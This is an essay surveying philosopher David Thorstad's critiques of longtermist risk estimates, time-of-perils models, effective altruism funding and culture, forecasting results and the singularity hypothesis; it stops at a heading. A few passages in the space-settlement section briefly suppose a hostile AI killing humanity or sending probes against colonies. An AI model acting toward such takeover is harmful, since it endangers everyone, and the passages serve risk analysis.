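# David Thorstad's critiques of existential risk pessimism and AI risk arguments

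## Thorstad's career, his research on rationality and his criticism of effective altruism

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who works on rationality and the ethics of the long-term future. In his best-known papers, he argues that the case for spending heavily to prevent human extinction is weaker than its defenders think, and he argues mostly from premises they accept. Thorstad studied philosophy and mathematics at Haverford College, received his PhD from Harvard in May 2020, and spent the next three years at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford center for research on how to do the most good. He moved to Vanderbilt in August 2023 and was an assistant professor there as of August 2026, according to the university's *Faculty* page. He was also a visiting fellow at the Center for Philosophy of Science in spring 2026, according to its announcement *New Episode of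 Conversations at the Center* (2026). He edited *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025) with Hilary Greaves, who directed the Oxford institute, and Jacob Barrett, now a colleague at Vanderbilt.

Effective altruism, the movement he writes about most, tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It funds much of the work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Effective altruists often compare options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A program with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. Expected values become enormous when the calculation includes the far future. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives this century and none if it doesn't. Cutting the chance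 of extinction by one in a million is then worth a million lives in expectation, provided that the calculation counts lives that would otherwise never begin. Much of the case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority (in strong forms the most important one), rests on calculations like this.

Many critics object to the ethics behind the longtermist calculation. Kieran Setiya, reviewing *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's 2022 book in defense of longtermism, appealed to the intuition that creating happy people is morally neutral, which would remove most of the trillion lives from the calculation. Others question the decision theory, as Richard Pettigrew did when he worked out what some leading theories of risk-averse choice imply for longtermism. In his main papers, Thorstad accepts expected value theory and the total view of population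 ethics, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever enjoys it and whenever. He disputes the figures and models used in the calculation. Thorstad's *Blog update* (2023) describes this shared ground as a distinctive feature of his approach. It means that a longtermist can't answer him by saying that he has the wrong moral theory, but also that his case depends on empirical claims about risk and growth, which are hard to settle.

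Thorstad also declines to put numbers on his doubts. In comments on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he explains that he calls an argument "inconclusive" and lets readers choose their own probabilities, because his papers don't support a precise figure and academic referees would strike one out. Most of those readers are more skeptical than he is. By his account, leading journals most often reject his papers on effective altruism because an editor or referee thinks the views he criticizes are too weak to deserve a reply. This is a fair defense of his approach to academic writing, but it is less helpful to readers who accept expected value theory, because they need a probability to calculate expected value.

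### Bounded rationality and cluelessness

Someone can grant expected value theory for the sake of argument without holding that people should calculate expected values. Much of Thorstad's other research, including his book *Inquiry under Bounds*, concerns bounded rationality, or what rationality requires of agents with limited time, information and computing ability. An ideal reasoner would have consistent probabilities for everything and always pick the option with the highest expected value, but real people spend time and effort on each calculation and make mistakes. In his work on accuracy and coherence, for instance, Thorstad argues that bounded thinkers face a trade-off between beliefs that fit together and beliefs that are true.

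He relies on a distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns the act or belief an agent ends up with, and procedural rationality, which concerns how the agent got there. A doctor in a crowded emergency room who sorts patients with three quick questions will sometimes send the wrong one home. That choice is a bad one given everything in the patient's file, but using the three questions may still have been the rational way to decide.

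In *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen, a colleague at the Oxford institute, apply this distinction to a puzzle about the long-run effects of ordinary acts. Whether someone drives to work or takes the bus changes the traffic, which changes who meets whom and eventually which people are born. Over centuries, such effects may outweigh everything the commuter can foresee, and the commuter has no idea whether they will be good or bad. If what matters most about a choice is unknowable, the agent seems to have no basis for choosing, which Thorstad and Mogensen call the problem of decision paralysis. If the agent must at least try to work out the effects, deliberation will take up too much time, which is the problem of decision-making demandingness. They reject the existing solutions and turn to heuristics, simple rules that reduce or ignore information about distant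 consequences. Depending on features of the decision problem, following such a rule can be the rational procedure even though it leaves out the largest effects.

The Forum post *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* challenges the paper on the grounds that a rule that works over months may not work over millennia. Thorstad and Mogensen's later joint paper gives this objection some support. They concede that evidence about which decision procedures succeed over long timescales is "severely impoverished", and that we wouldn't be so uncertain if it were better. I think a modest defense still holds for the commuter, since the heuristic takes little effort and no more demanding procedure has a better long-run record. That defense gives little reassurance to a government setting climate policy.

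### Robust satisficing

Mogensen and Thorstad take up the government's problem in the later paper, *Tough enough?* (2022). They examine methods that engineers and policy analysts use under deep uncertainty, where people can list plausible futures but can't say how likely each one is. The methods come from Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization. An analyst builds a computer model, runs it many times with different assumptions, and looks for policies that do acceptably across the whole collection of futures. In one study of greenhouse gas policy, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and a mixture of the two across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The mixture could beat the tax alone if consumers had different preferences and either new technologies brought increasing returns or people learned about them by adopting them.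 The decision rule that goes with such methods, robust satisficing, is to choose the option that is good enough over the widest range of possibilities.

The rule can differ from expected value maximization. For example, a hypothetical coastal town can build either a sea wall designed for the official forecast, worth $100 million if the forecast is right and $10 million if it is wrong, or an adjustable scheme worth $50 million either way. The evidence is consistent with any probability from 20% to 80% that the forecast is right, and the town's best guess is 60%.

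| Probability that the forecast holds | Sea wall, expected value | Adjustable scheme, expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $28 million | $50 million |
| 60% (best guess) | $64 million | $50 million |
| 80% | $82 million | $50 million |

A town that maximizes expected value on its best guess builds the wall. If the town instead counts anything above $45 million as good enough, the wall falls short whenever the probability is below about 39%, while the adjustable scheme meets the threshold across the whole range. A robust satisficer therefore builds the scheme. This choice depends on the satisficing threshold as well as the wish for robustness. A robust rule without the threshold, such as the operations researcher Martin Starr's 1966 proposal to pick the option that is best over the largest share of the range, would favor the wall, which is the better option over roughly 59% of it.

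Mogensen and Thorstad raise two worries about the rule. The first is that it may reintroduce the probabilities it was meant to avoid. The town doesn't have to weigh one part of the range against another, because the scheme passes throughout. If every option failed somewhere, the town would have to judge which failure covers more of the range, and that looks a lot like assigning probabilities to probabilities. An influential 1972 definition of robustness, by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, is equivalent to treating all the long-run plans as equally likely and scoring each one 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the worry may be answerable.

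Their second worry is why anyone should settle for good enough. In response, they borrow from voting theory, treating each admissible probability assignment as a voter. Under approval voting, each voter endorses every acceptable candidate and the most widely endorsed candidate wins. Robust satisficing may share the virtues claimed for that system, but its results also depend on where the threshold for acceptability is set. If the town sets it at $60 million, the scheme never passes and the rule selects the wall; at $25 million, both options always pass and the rule doesn't decide between them. Mogensen and Thorstad report finding no account in the RAND work of how close to the best option is close enough. Thorstad has since developed the idea that planners' tools are heuristics, suited to institutions as rules of thumb are to individuals.

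### The blog

Thorstad uses his blog, Reflective Altruism, to try to improve effective altruism through academic research, from inside and outside the movement. Some series present his papers on [how to value risk reduction](#), the singularity hypothesis and the scope of longtermism, while "Exaggerating the risks" and "Epistemics" examine particular risk estimates and how people in the movement form beliefs. "Academics review *What We Owe the Future*" covers Setiya's review, Richard Chappell's largely favorable one and Regina Rini's, which focuses on how much longtermism demands and how little anyone can know about existential risk. Thorstad paused that series partly because later reviews didn't impress him. "Papers I learned from" has covered Harry Lloyd on discounting the future, Pettigrew on risk aversion, and a reply to Pettigrew by Nikhil Venkatesh and Kacper Kowalczyk. "Harms" lists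 downsides of preventing existential risk, such as surveillance and delayed technology. In a funding request for the blog, also titled *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad warned potential donors that if near-term risk really is very high, "I might be among the worst people ever born." Manifund gave him twice what he had asked for.

### Money, institutions and belonging

Thorstad objects that billionaire philanthropy lets a few donors make decisions that are supposed to be based on evidence. Matrice Jacobine (2024) summarized the argument for the EA Forum in *Billionaire philanthropy*. Drawing on the Christianization of Roman giving and on America's Gilded Age, Thorstad suggests that philanthropists find it hard to criticize the institutions that made them rich, and that they apply methods from their own industries to fields that work differently. He thinks the first tendency may help explain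 why effective altruists responded so coolly to the "institutional critique", the complaint that they neglect political and economic reform.

Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to the movement, answered in the comments that this was psychologizing. He argued that critics should first show that some specific reform would do more good, and only then ask why others fail to see it. A commenter named Jason replied that people who point out a conflict of interest don't normally have to prove biased decisions. David Mathers gave the most telling reply, because he looked at where the money went. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker backed by the donors Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had funded work against mass incarceration when the wider movement took little interest, so its donors probably pulled the movement to the left on some issues. This weakens the claim about conservative bias, but power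 remains just as concentrated, as Mathers more or less allows.

Defenders of large-scale giving also argue that undemocratic decisions are permissible when they prevent very serious errors. A commenter on *High stakes instrumentalism and billionaire philanthropy* points out that the law could, for example, reserve a fund for global health and let voters decide how to spend it within that field. If such an arrangement prevented the same errors, the high stakes would no longer justify leaving everything to the donor.

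The collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022 illustrated this complaint. Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's main funders. Thorstad argues that the movement still depends on major donors, with Tuna and Moskovitz now in a similar position. He also doubts that the movement's institutions act on outside scrutiny. He recalls that Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of its better-known reports, but didn't always act when a review was unenthusiastic.

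Thorstad himself gives the best reply to that second doubt. In *Getting it right* (Thorstad, 2026), he praises effective altruists for engaging with critics and paying for criticism. The EA Forum ran a $120,000 criticism contest in 2022, Open Philanthropy ran a $225,000 contest on its views about AI in 2023, and at least 115 Forum posts have discussed his work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder close to the movement, supports his current research. Few movements treat their critics so well, as he acknowledges, but prizes for criticism don't change who controls the budget.

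Thorstad's "Belonging" series, on the culture of effective altruism, discusses a racist email that the philosopher Nick Bostrom sent in the 1990s and apologized for in 2023, as well as *TIME* magazine's investigation of sexual harassment in the movement. An anonymous commenter on *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive* agreed that the email was needlessly offensive and called for an apology. The post itself urges the movement to stay welcoming to neurodiverse people too. Thorstad was glad to add nothing to the series in 2024, which he found a calmer year.

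He has continued to criticize conference invitations. His series "Human biodiversity" is named after a label for claims about genetic differences between races, which he regards as the latest form of race science. One of his main examples is Manifest, an annual forecasting conference. By his count, every Manifest from 2023 to 2026 featured speakers he objects to. Among them was the writer Richard Hanania, whose 2023 talk became a book signing after protests and who returned as a special guest in 2024. One of the organizers replied in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* that what a speaker can add matters more than a spotless past, and that he found some of Hanania's posts distasteful but his longer writing worthwhile. The conference website listed 57 featured speakers for 2024, most of whom drew no complaint.

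The numbers also allow a less favorable reading. A commenter on *Our sessions and guests were mostly not controversial* counted sign-ups for the disputed Saturday sessions and found that several ranked first or second in their time slots. The organizer's defense is also more convincing for a single invitation than for four years of them. It is unclear how much of this reflects on effective altruism, since Manifest belongs more to the neighboring rationalist and forecasting scene, and Thorstad himself says that these ideas play a smaller role in many parts of effective altruism than among rationalists.

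## Does higher existential risk make preventing it more valuable?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which he revised and published as *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that under many assumptions, higher existential risk makes reducing it less valuable. Advocates of spending more to reduce existential risk usually begin by arguing that the risk is high, since a likely disaster seems to deserve more effort than an unlikely one. Thorstad examines two claims that often go together. Existential risk pessimism holds that existential risk this century is very high (he uses 20%). The astronomical value thesis holds that the best available ways to reduce existential risk have astronomically high expected value. He thinks the first claim threatens the second unless the danger will soon pass.

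### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model by Thomas Adamczewski and Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*. In the model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1−r)/r, or 4v at a risk of 20% and 999v at 0.1%.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving later risks unchanged, is worth fv, whatever r is. At 20% risk, a 10% cut removes two percentage points. Surviving the century is worth 5v (v for the century itself and 4v for what may follow), so the cut is worth 0.1v. At 2% risk, the same 10% cut removes only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the cut is again worth 0.1v. On this model, higher risk makes the cut larger in percentage points but makes survival less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly.

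Even abolishing this century's risk is therefore worth no more than v, the value of one century. That is still a great deal, though not astronomical. A project that reliably cut extinction risk by a tenth would be worth 0.1v, or a billion lives if a century holds ten billion. Saving that many lives would cost $5 trillion at roughly $5,000 each, the charity evaluator GiveWell's 2021 estimate for malaria nets, so the project would be a bargain at a small fraction of that price. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today.

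Other versions of the model mostly turn high risk into a handicap:

| Version of the model | Value of the cut | At 20% risk | At 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Model, 10% cut | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Cut of one percentage point | fv/r | 0.05v | 0.5v |
| 10% cut, value of centuries grows linearly | fv/r | 0.5v | 5v |
| 10% cut, value grows quadratically | fv(2−r)/r² | 4.5v | 495v |
| 10% cut in every century | fv/[(1−f)r] | 0.56v | 5.6v |

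Faster growth makes reducing risk more valuable, especially where risk is low. With cubic growth, which might describe a civilization settling the stars in every direction, the 10% cut is worth 60.5v at 20% risk and about 73,500v at 2%. Thorstad doubts that such growth will start soon, and growth that starts late adds little if humanity probably won't survive that long. If he is right, longtermists who argue that risk is high weaken their own case for reducing it.

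### The time of perils

The escape he takes most seriously is the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, counting this one, and r_l the risk per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

fv[1−(1−r)^N] + fr(1−r)^(N−1)V_safe,

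where V_safe = v(1−r_l)/r_l is the value of a future at the lower risk. The first term covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds v. The second multiplies the extra chance of reaching safety by the value of being safe.

If r = 20%, f = 10% and N = 2, the extra chance of reaching safety is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.6%. If later risk is 0.1% per century, V_safe is 999v and the cut is worth about 16v. If later risk is 0.01%, the cut is worth about 160v. (The text of the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 for the 0.1% case, but the formula and the draft's own table both give 16.) With twenty dangerous centuries instead of two, the 160v falls to 3v, and with fifty it falls to 0.1v, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. The 160v also assumes that safety lasts. If one century in every hundred were as dangerous as the present one, it would fall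 to about 8v.

The formula also implies that higher risk makes a proportional cut more valuable, provided that the danger is brief, which restores much of the intuition that Thorstad set out to overturn. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth 16v when present risk is 20% and only 2v when it is 2%. The second term keeps rising with r until r reaches 1/N, which is 50% here.

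### Reasons to expect safety

Sagan thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will mature by acquiring "civilizational virtues" such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen quickly or how far it would lower the risk, which would have to fall 200-fold to go from 20% to 0.1%. To estimate what unity could contribute, he considers a country with 5% of the world's population that came to care about everyone. It would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. This usefully puts a number on a vague hope, but it limits only the country's reason to act, not how far the risk would fall. Twenty times the effort could achieve nothing if no remedy works, or reduce the risk far more than twentyfold if a good remedy takes little effort. Thorstad's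 objection that Sagan and Ord give too little detail is harder to answer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model offers a reason why existential risk might fall. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally moves workers and research into safety. In the model, consumption raises existential risk and safety output lowers it. Under some conditions, risk falls towards zero fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad rates this among the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he points out that pessimists mostly fear new technology, such as engineered pathogens and AI, and that technology drives growth in both the consumption and safety sectors. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord himself worries that technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could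 also be used to send them towards it. And real societies don't allocate resources optimally, because each country would rather let others pay for protection that benefits everyone. This last objection seems the strongest, although it also gives philanthropists a reason to fund what governments neglect.

Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but pessimists attribute very little of the risk to nature. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists." Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that a few colonies would be enough. Some settlers would leave for religious or moral reasons, or to escape these dangers, and would cut off contact, while a hostile AI that spreads as information needs someone to receive it. One commenter answered that such an AI could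 send a killer probe instead, since a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Another answered that colonies would depend on Earth's industry for a long time. Settlements around other stars would be safer, but if they take two thousand years to build, N is 20 and the formula gives 3v at best.

The largest gap in Thorstad's case, which he acknowledges in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, is that it sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single power able to manage every other risk. Many pessimists think AI is the main danger, and many also expect it to bring lasting safety. In a second post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall borrows Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between state risks, such as nuclear war, which persist for as long as the weapons exist, and transition risks, which people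 face once. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition risk. If humanity survives it, or if such AI turns out to be impossible, that risk is over. A benign system with a permanent lead over its rivals might also suppress the other risks. Rendall gives something like a 5% or 10% chance that AI, space settlement or some unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he said it was his subjective judgment.

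Rendall also objects to treating the level of risk as known. The Stern Review, a 2006 British report on climate economics, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, because over long periods the lower estimate accounts for nearly all of the chance of survival. This makes the future more valuable, but it doesn't by itself raise the value of a proportional cut in risk on the Simple Model, because that value, fv, doesn't depend on r. Uncertainty about the level of risk helps the pessimist only if later risk may be low while present risk is high, as in the time of perils hypothesis.

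### Errors in published estimates

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) examines figures that longtermists quote. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there will be 10^16 future lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. This holds only if the cut applies to cumulative risk, the chance that catastrophe strikes at any point in the billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, risk per century must stay below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20%. Most of that drop would have to happen in centuries that people alive today can do little to affect. Bostrom could reply that later generations may reduce the risk themselves, but he would then be relying on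 the time of perils hypothesis.

The next error is to ignore background risk, meaning all the other things that might kill everyone. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what it would cost to save a year of life by spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad keeps their other figures and adds a total risk of 20% or 1% per century. For one of their three ways of estimating biological risk, the cost per life-year changes as follows:

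| Assumption | 20% total risk | 1% total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No background risk (original estimate) | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| Biological risk falls in every century | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| Biological risk falls in this century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year. At 20% total risk, the biosecurity program costs far more than that per life-year, though the lower cost estimates would still be acceptable to many governments, which value a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars. At 1% total risk, whether the program meets the benchmark depends on whether its benefit persists.

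Finally, Thorstad accuses longtermists of confusing the number of people a region could support with the number likely to live there. William MacAskill pictures five million groups of ten billion people still to come. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born. Thorstad also adjusts a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. If each colony instead takes a thousand years to fill up before sending settlers five light-years further, a longtermist project beats global health spending only when extinction risk is below about 0.145% per century, compared with 1.34% in the original. These corrections are a problem for anyone who treats the maximum population as a forecast. They matter less in an expected value calculation, where a small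 chance of a huge population can outweigh a likely decline. Thorstad also notes that digital minds, if people can create them, might multiply much more easily than humans.

### How often the far future decides

Even if longtermists can fix all their estimates, Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism*, the far future rarely settles what to do. It does so when an option is best overall because its expected long-term benefits are larger than the short-term effects of any alternative. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the Space Guard Survey was such an option. Since the 1990s, this American program has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide, for $70 million. An asteroid that size hits Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. If an undetected impact had a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, and 10^16 lives lie ahead, the survey cost about $42 per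 expected life saved, assuming that advance warning would have prevented extinction.

The effects of most choices tend to fade, so the probability of a large long-run effect may drop faster than the size of the effect grows. Thorstad calls this rapid diminution. For example, if an act's long-run effects follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than fifty is below one in a million. His other two obstacles, also described in Riley Harris's summary, are washing out, where good and bad effects are too hard to predict and cancel in expectation, and option unawareness, where people don't recognize the options that would help most.

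This is a good answer to Cotton-Barratt, who has suggested using goals that track far-future value to choose even topics of dinner-table conversation. It is much less of a problem for a foundation, which can ignore ordinary choices and needs to find only one more opportunity like the Space Guard Survey.

### A small chance of a safe future

Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger, accepts much of this but thinks it hardly matters. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025), he supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, perhaps with very advanced AI, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Together, these assumptions reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of only 100, which is trivial if the future might hold 10^52 people.

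The argument doesn't need such large numbers. With 10% credence in the 160v case above and 90% in the Simple Model, a 10% cut in risk is worth about 16v, compared with 0.1v on the Simple Model alone. Even a 1-in-1,600 chance of the 160v case would double the Simple Model's figure. In his 2022 paper, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". Richard Chappell rightly objects that this isn't enough, because a hypothesis that is probably false can still supply most of the expected value, so a critic has to show that its probability is negligible.

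Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that longtermists assume probabilities such as 1% or 10% without arguing for them. The hypothesis they need, the "time of perils", combines the claims that existential risk is 10–20% this century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years or more. Nobody gives 1% to every story of this kind. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says that he might give it less than 10^−100. David Mathers, a commenter, pointed out that people want to survive and will work to make themselves safe, while hardly anyone wants endless carols. That seems a good enough reason not to treat the time of perils as an arbitrary story, though it doesn't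 justify a probability of 10%.

Thorstad also has a cumulative reply, which he calls shedding zeroes. Longtermists give up a few orders of magnitude of value to doubts about the time of perils, a few more to doubts about population, and others to doubts about their moral theory. He thinks their case can survive this once, but not a dozen times. Whether he is right depends on the initial estimate. Three tenfold discounts reduce 160v to 0.16v, close to the Simple Model's value, while a dozen reduce 10^52 lives only to 10^40. The doubts also overlap, because digital minds are more likely to fill the galaxy in a world where AI makes civilization safe. Multiplying the discounts as if they were independent therefore counts some of the same doubt twice.

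The very large starting figures also raise the problem of fanaticism, the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough good is better than a certain, moderate good. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues for this view, but many people take it as a sign that expected value theory has gone wrong. Some would ignore chances below a threshold, which the mathematician Émile Borel put at one in a million and the philosopher Bradley Monton at one in two quadrillion. Thorstad argues that if a longtermist's case depends on enough doubtful claims, its probability will fall below even Monton's threshold. Bentham's Bulldog accepts fanaticism and adds that the expected value of the future is probably infinite. But as one of his commenters observed, if any chance of infinite value makes one option infinitely good, the same chance makes every option infinitely good, so the options can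 no longer be compared.

None of this applies to Rendall's more modest estimate. With a 10% credence in lasting safety, the risk reduction in the worked example has about a 1 in 625 chance of making the difference. That is far above either threshold, so someone who rejects fanaticism still has to explain why 10% is too high.

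## The evidence for high risk estimates and an intelligence explosion

Thorstad assumes a 20% risk per century in his models for the sake of argument, but he thinks the true figure is substantially lower. His main reason is Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, he defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, meaning a low probability before considering the evidence for it. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises its probability to only about 1%.

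Anyone who accepts probability theory must accept the rule, so the dispute is over which claims start out improbable. In part 6 of *Epistemics*, Thorstad (2023) applies it to very high existential risk, the time of perils hypothesis and rapid growth in AI, on the grounds that most observers find these claims extraordinary. Their reaction supports a low prior only if it is a reliable guide to how probable the claims are.

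His two worked examples are easier to criticize, and neither has much to do with existential risk. The economist Robin Hanson dismissed human error in a few sentences as an explanation for the thousand or more most striking UFO reports, then gave substantial weight to the idea that secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, were behind some of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded from economics blogs that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. He pointed to real growth of 2.3% after the policy changed. Matthew Barnett checked the official data and found no clear change in the trend. Scott Sumner, the blogger Yudkowsky relied on, thought the new policy had helped but called "trillions" excessive. So Yudkowsky may have been right about the policy but overstated the loss.

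Thorstad's other complaints in the series concern how beliefs spread. In the first part of *Epistemics*, he argues that the movement's money buys prestige for its favorite topics, draws researchers to them and rewards conclusions the movement likes. He mentions $100,000 in prizes for papers at one conference symposium and $1.5 million for short arguments about AI risk. He also objects that much of the movement's research appears on blogs and forums without independent review, and that members defer too much to a few celebrities. In another part, he criticizes striking examples that make large benefits look easy to obtain. These complaints may explain how a poor estimate could become popular, but showing that an estimate is poor requires examining the estimate itself.

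### Ord's estimates and the forecasting tournament

Thorstad's first case study in "Exaggerating the risks" is Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, including 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Ord himself writes that even 20°C of warming would leave many coastal areas free of lethal heat, which makes it hard to see how climate change would kill everyone. *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report by John Halstead, puts the most likely warming at about 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at around 5%. Halstead struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

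This is good evidence that Ord's climate figure is too high. Lowering it would hardly change his total, because climate change accounts for less than 1% of it and AI for more than half. A critic who treats the climate figure as a sign that Ord's other estimates are also too high would have only weak evidence about the size of any error in his AI figure, because climate science gives forecasters far more to check than AI does.

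The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared estimates across many people. As Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks*, the 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They made forecasts alone and in teams, and earned rewards for good forecasts and persuasive explanations. The median estimates for 2100 were:

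| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Ord's figures also cover permanent collapse short of extinction and extend a few decades further, so they should be somewhat higher. Still, even the experts' medians are well below his, which favors Thorstad. However, months of argument in the tournament, with money at stake, barely brought the two groups closer together.

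Events since then have damaged the superforecasters' authority on AI. They expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compared later forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the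 scale of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though the result awaited formal validation when he wrote.

Someone who expects slow progress will also expect fewer years this century with dangerous AI, so these errors are a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, though not to any particular number. Todd scored only forecasts of how soon powerful AI would arrive, not of how likely it is to kill everyone. He also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

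### AI 2027

Thorstad's series also covers *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its timelines forecast uses two methods to estimate when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system that does an AI researcher's coding work thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply. One extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other, which Thorstad examined in an installment posted to the EA Forum on January 1, 2026, predicts when AI will max out a benchmark of research tasks and then adds time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work.

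The model has weaknesses. In one version of the first method, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into ten times the time the first one takes, so the assumption guarantees an explosion regardless of the data. The forecasters have also conceded to a critic that a graph they publicized didn't represent the model's typical output, and that the research benchmark perhaps shouldn't be in the model.

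The scenario has nonetheless held up well so far. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as it described. It projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning around $65 billion. The forecast was poorly justified, but it now deserves more credence than its methods warranted in 2025. However, events so far have tested only the run-up to the explosive growth it predicts.

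### What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad breaks it into three claims: the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow, this growth will accelerate for a sustained period, and it will continue until it causes a fundamental break in human history, after which humanity's fate depends on machines. The philosopher David Chalmers, one of the hypothesis's main defenders, considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

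Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth rates assumed in arguments for an intelligence explosion. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period of equal length. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises, and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date.

| Growth of intelligence | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
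|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2% a year | 35 years | almost 350 years |
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 2 years | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic, Nick Bostrom's 2014 model | 7.5 months | 17.9 months |

In Bostrom's model, intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Nobody expects this to literally happen, but the figures show why an explosion within months requires growth faster than ordinary exponential growth.

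Past growth is an unreliable guide to future growth. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and roughly eight billion people are alive. Population growth had slowed long before then, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad uses levels off at around 11 billion.

### Five reasons for doubt

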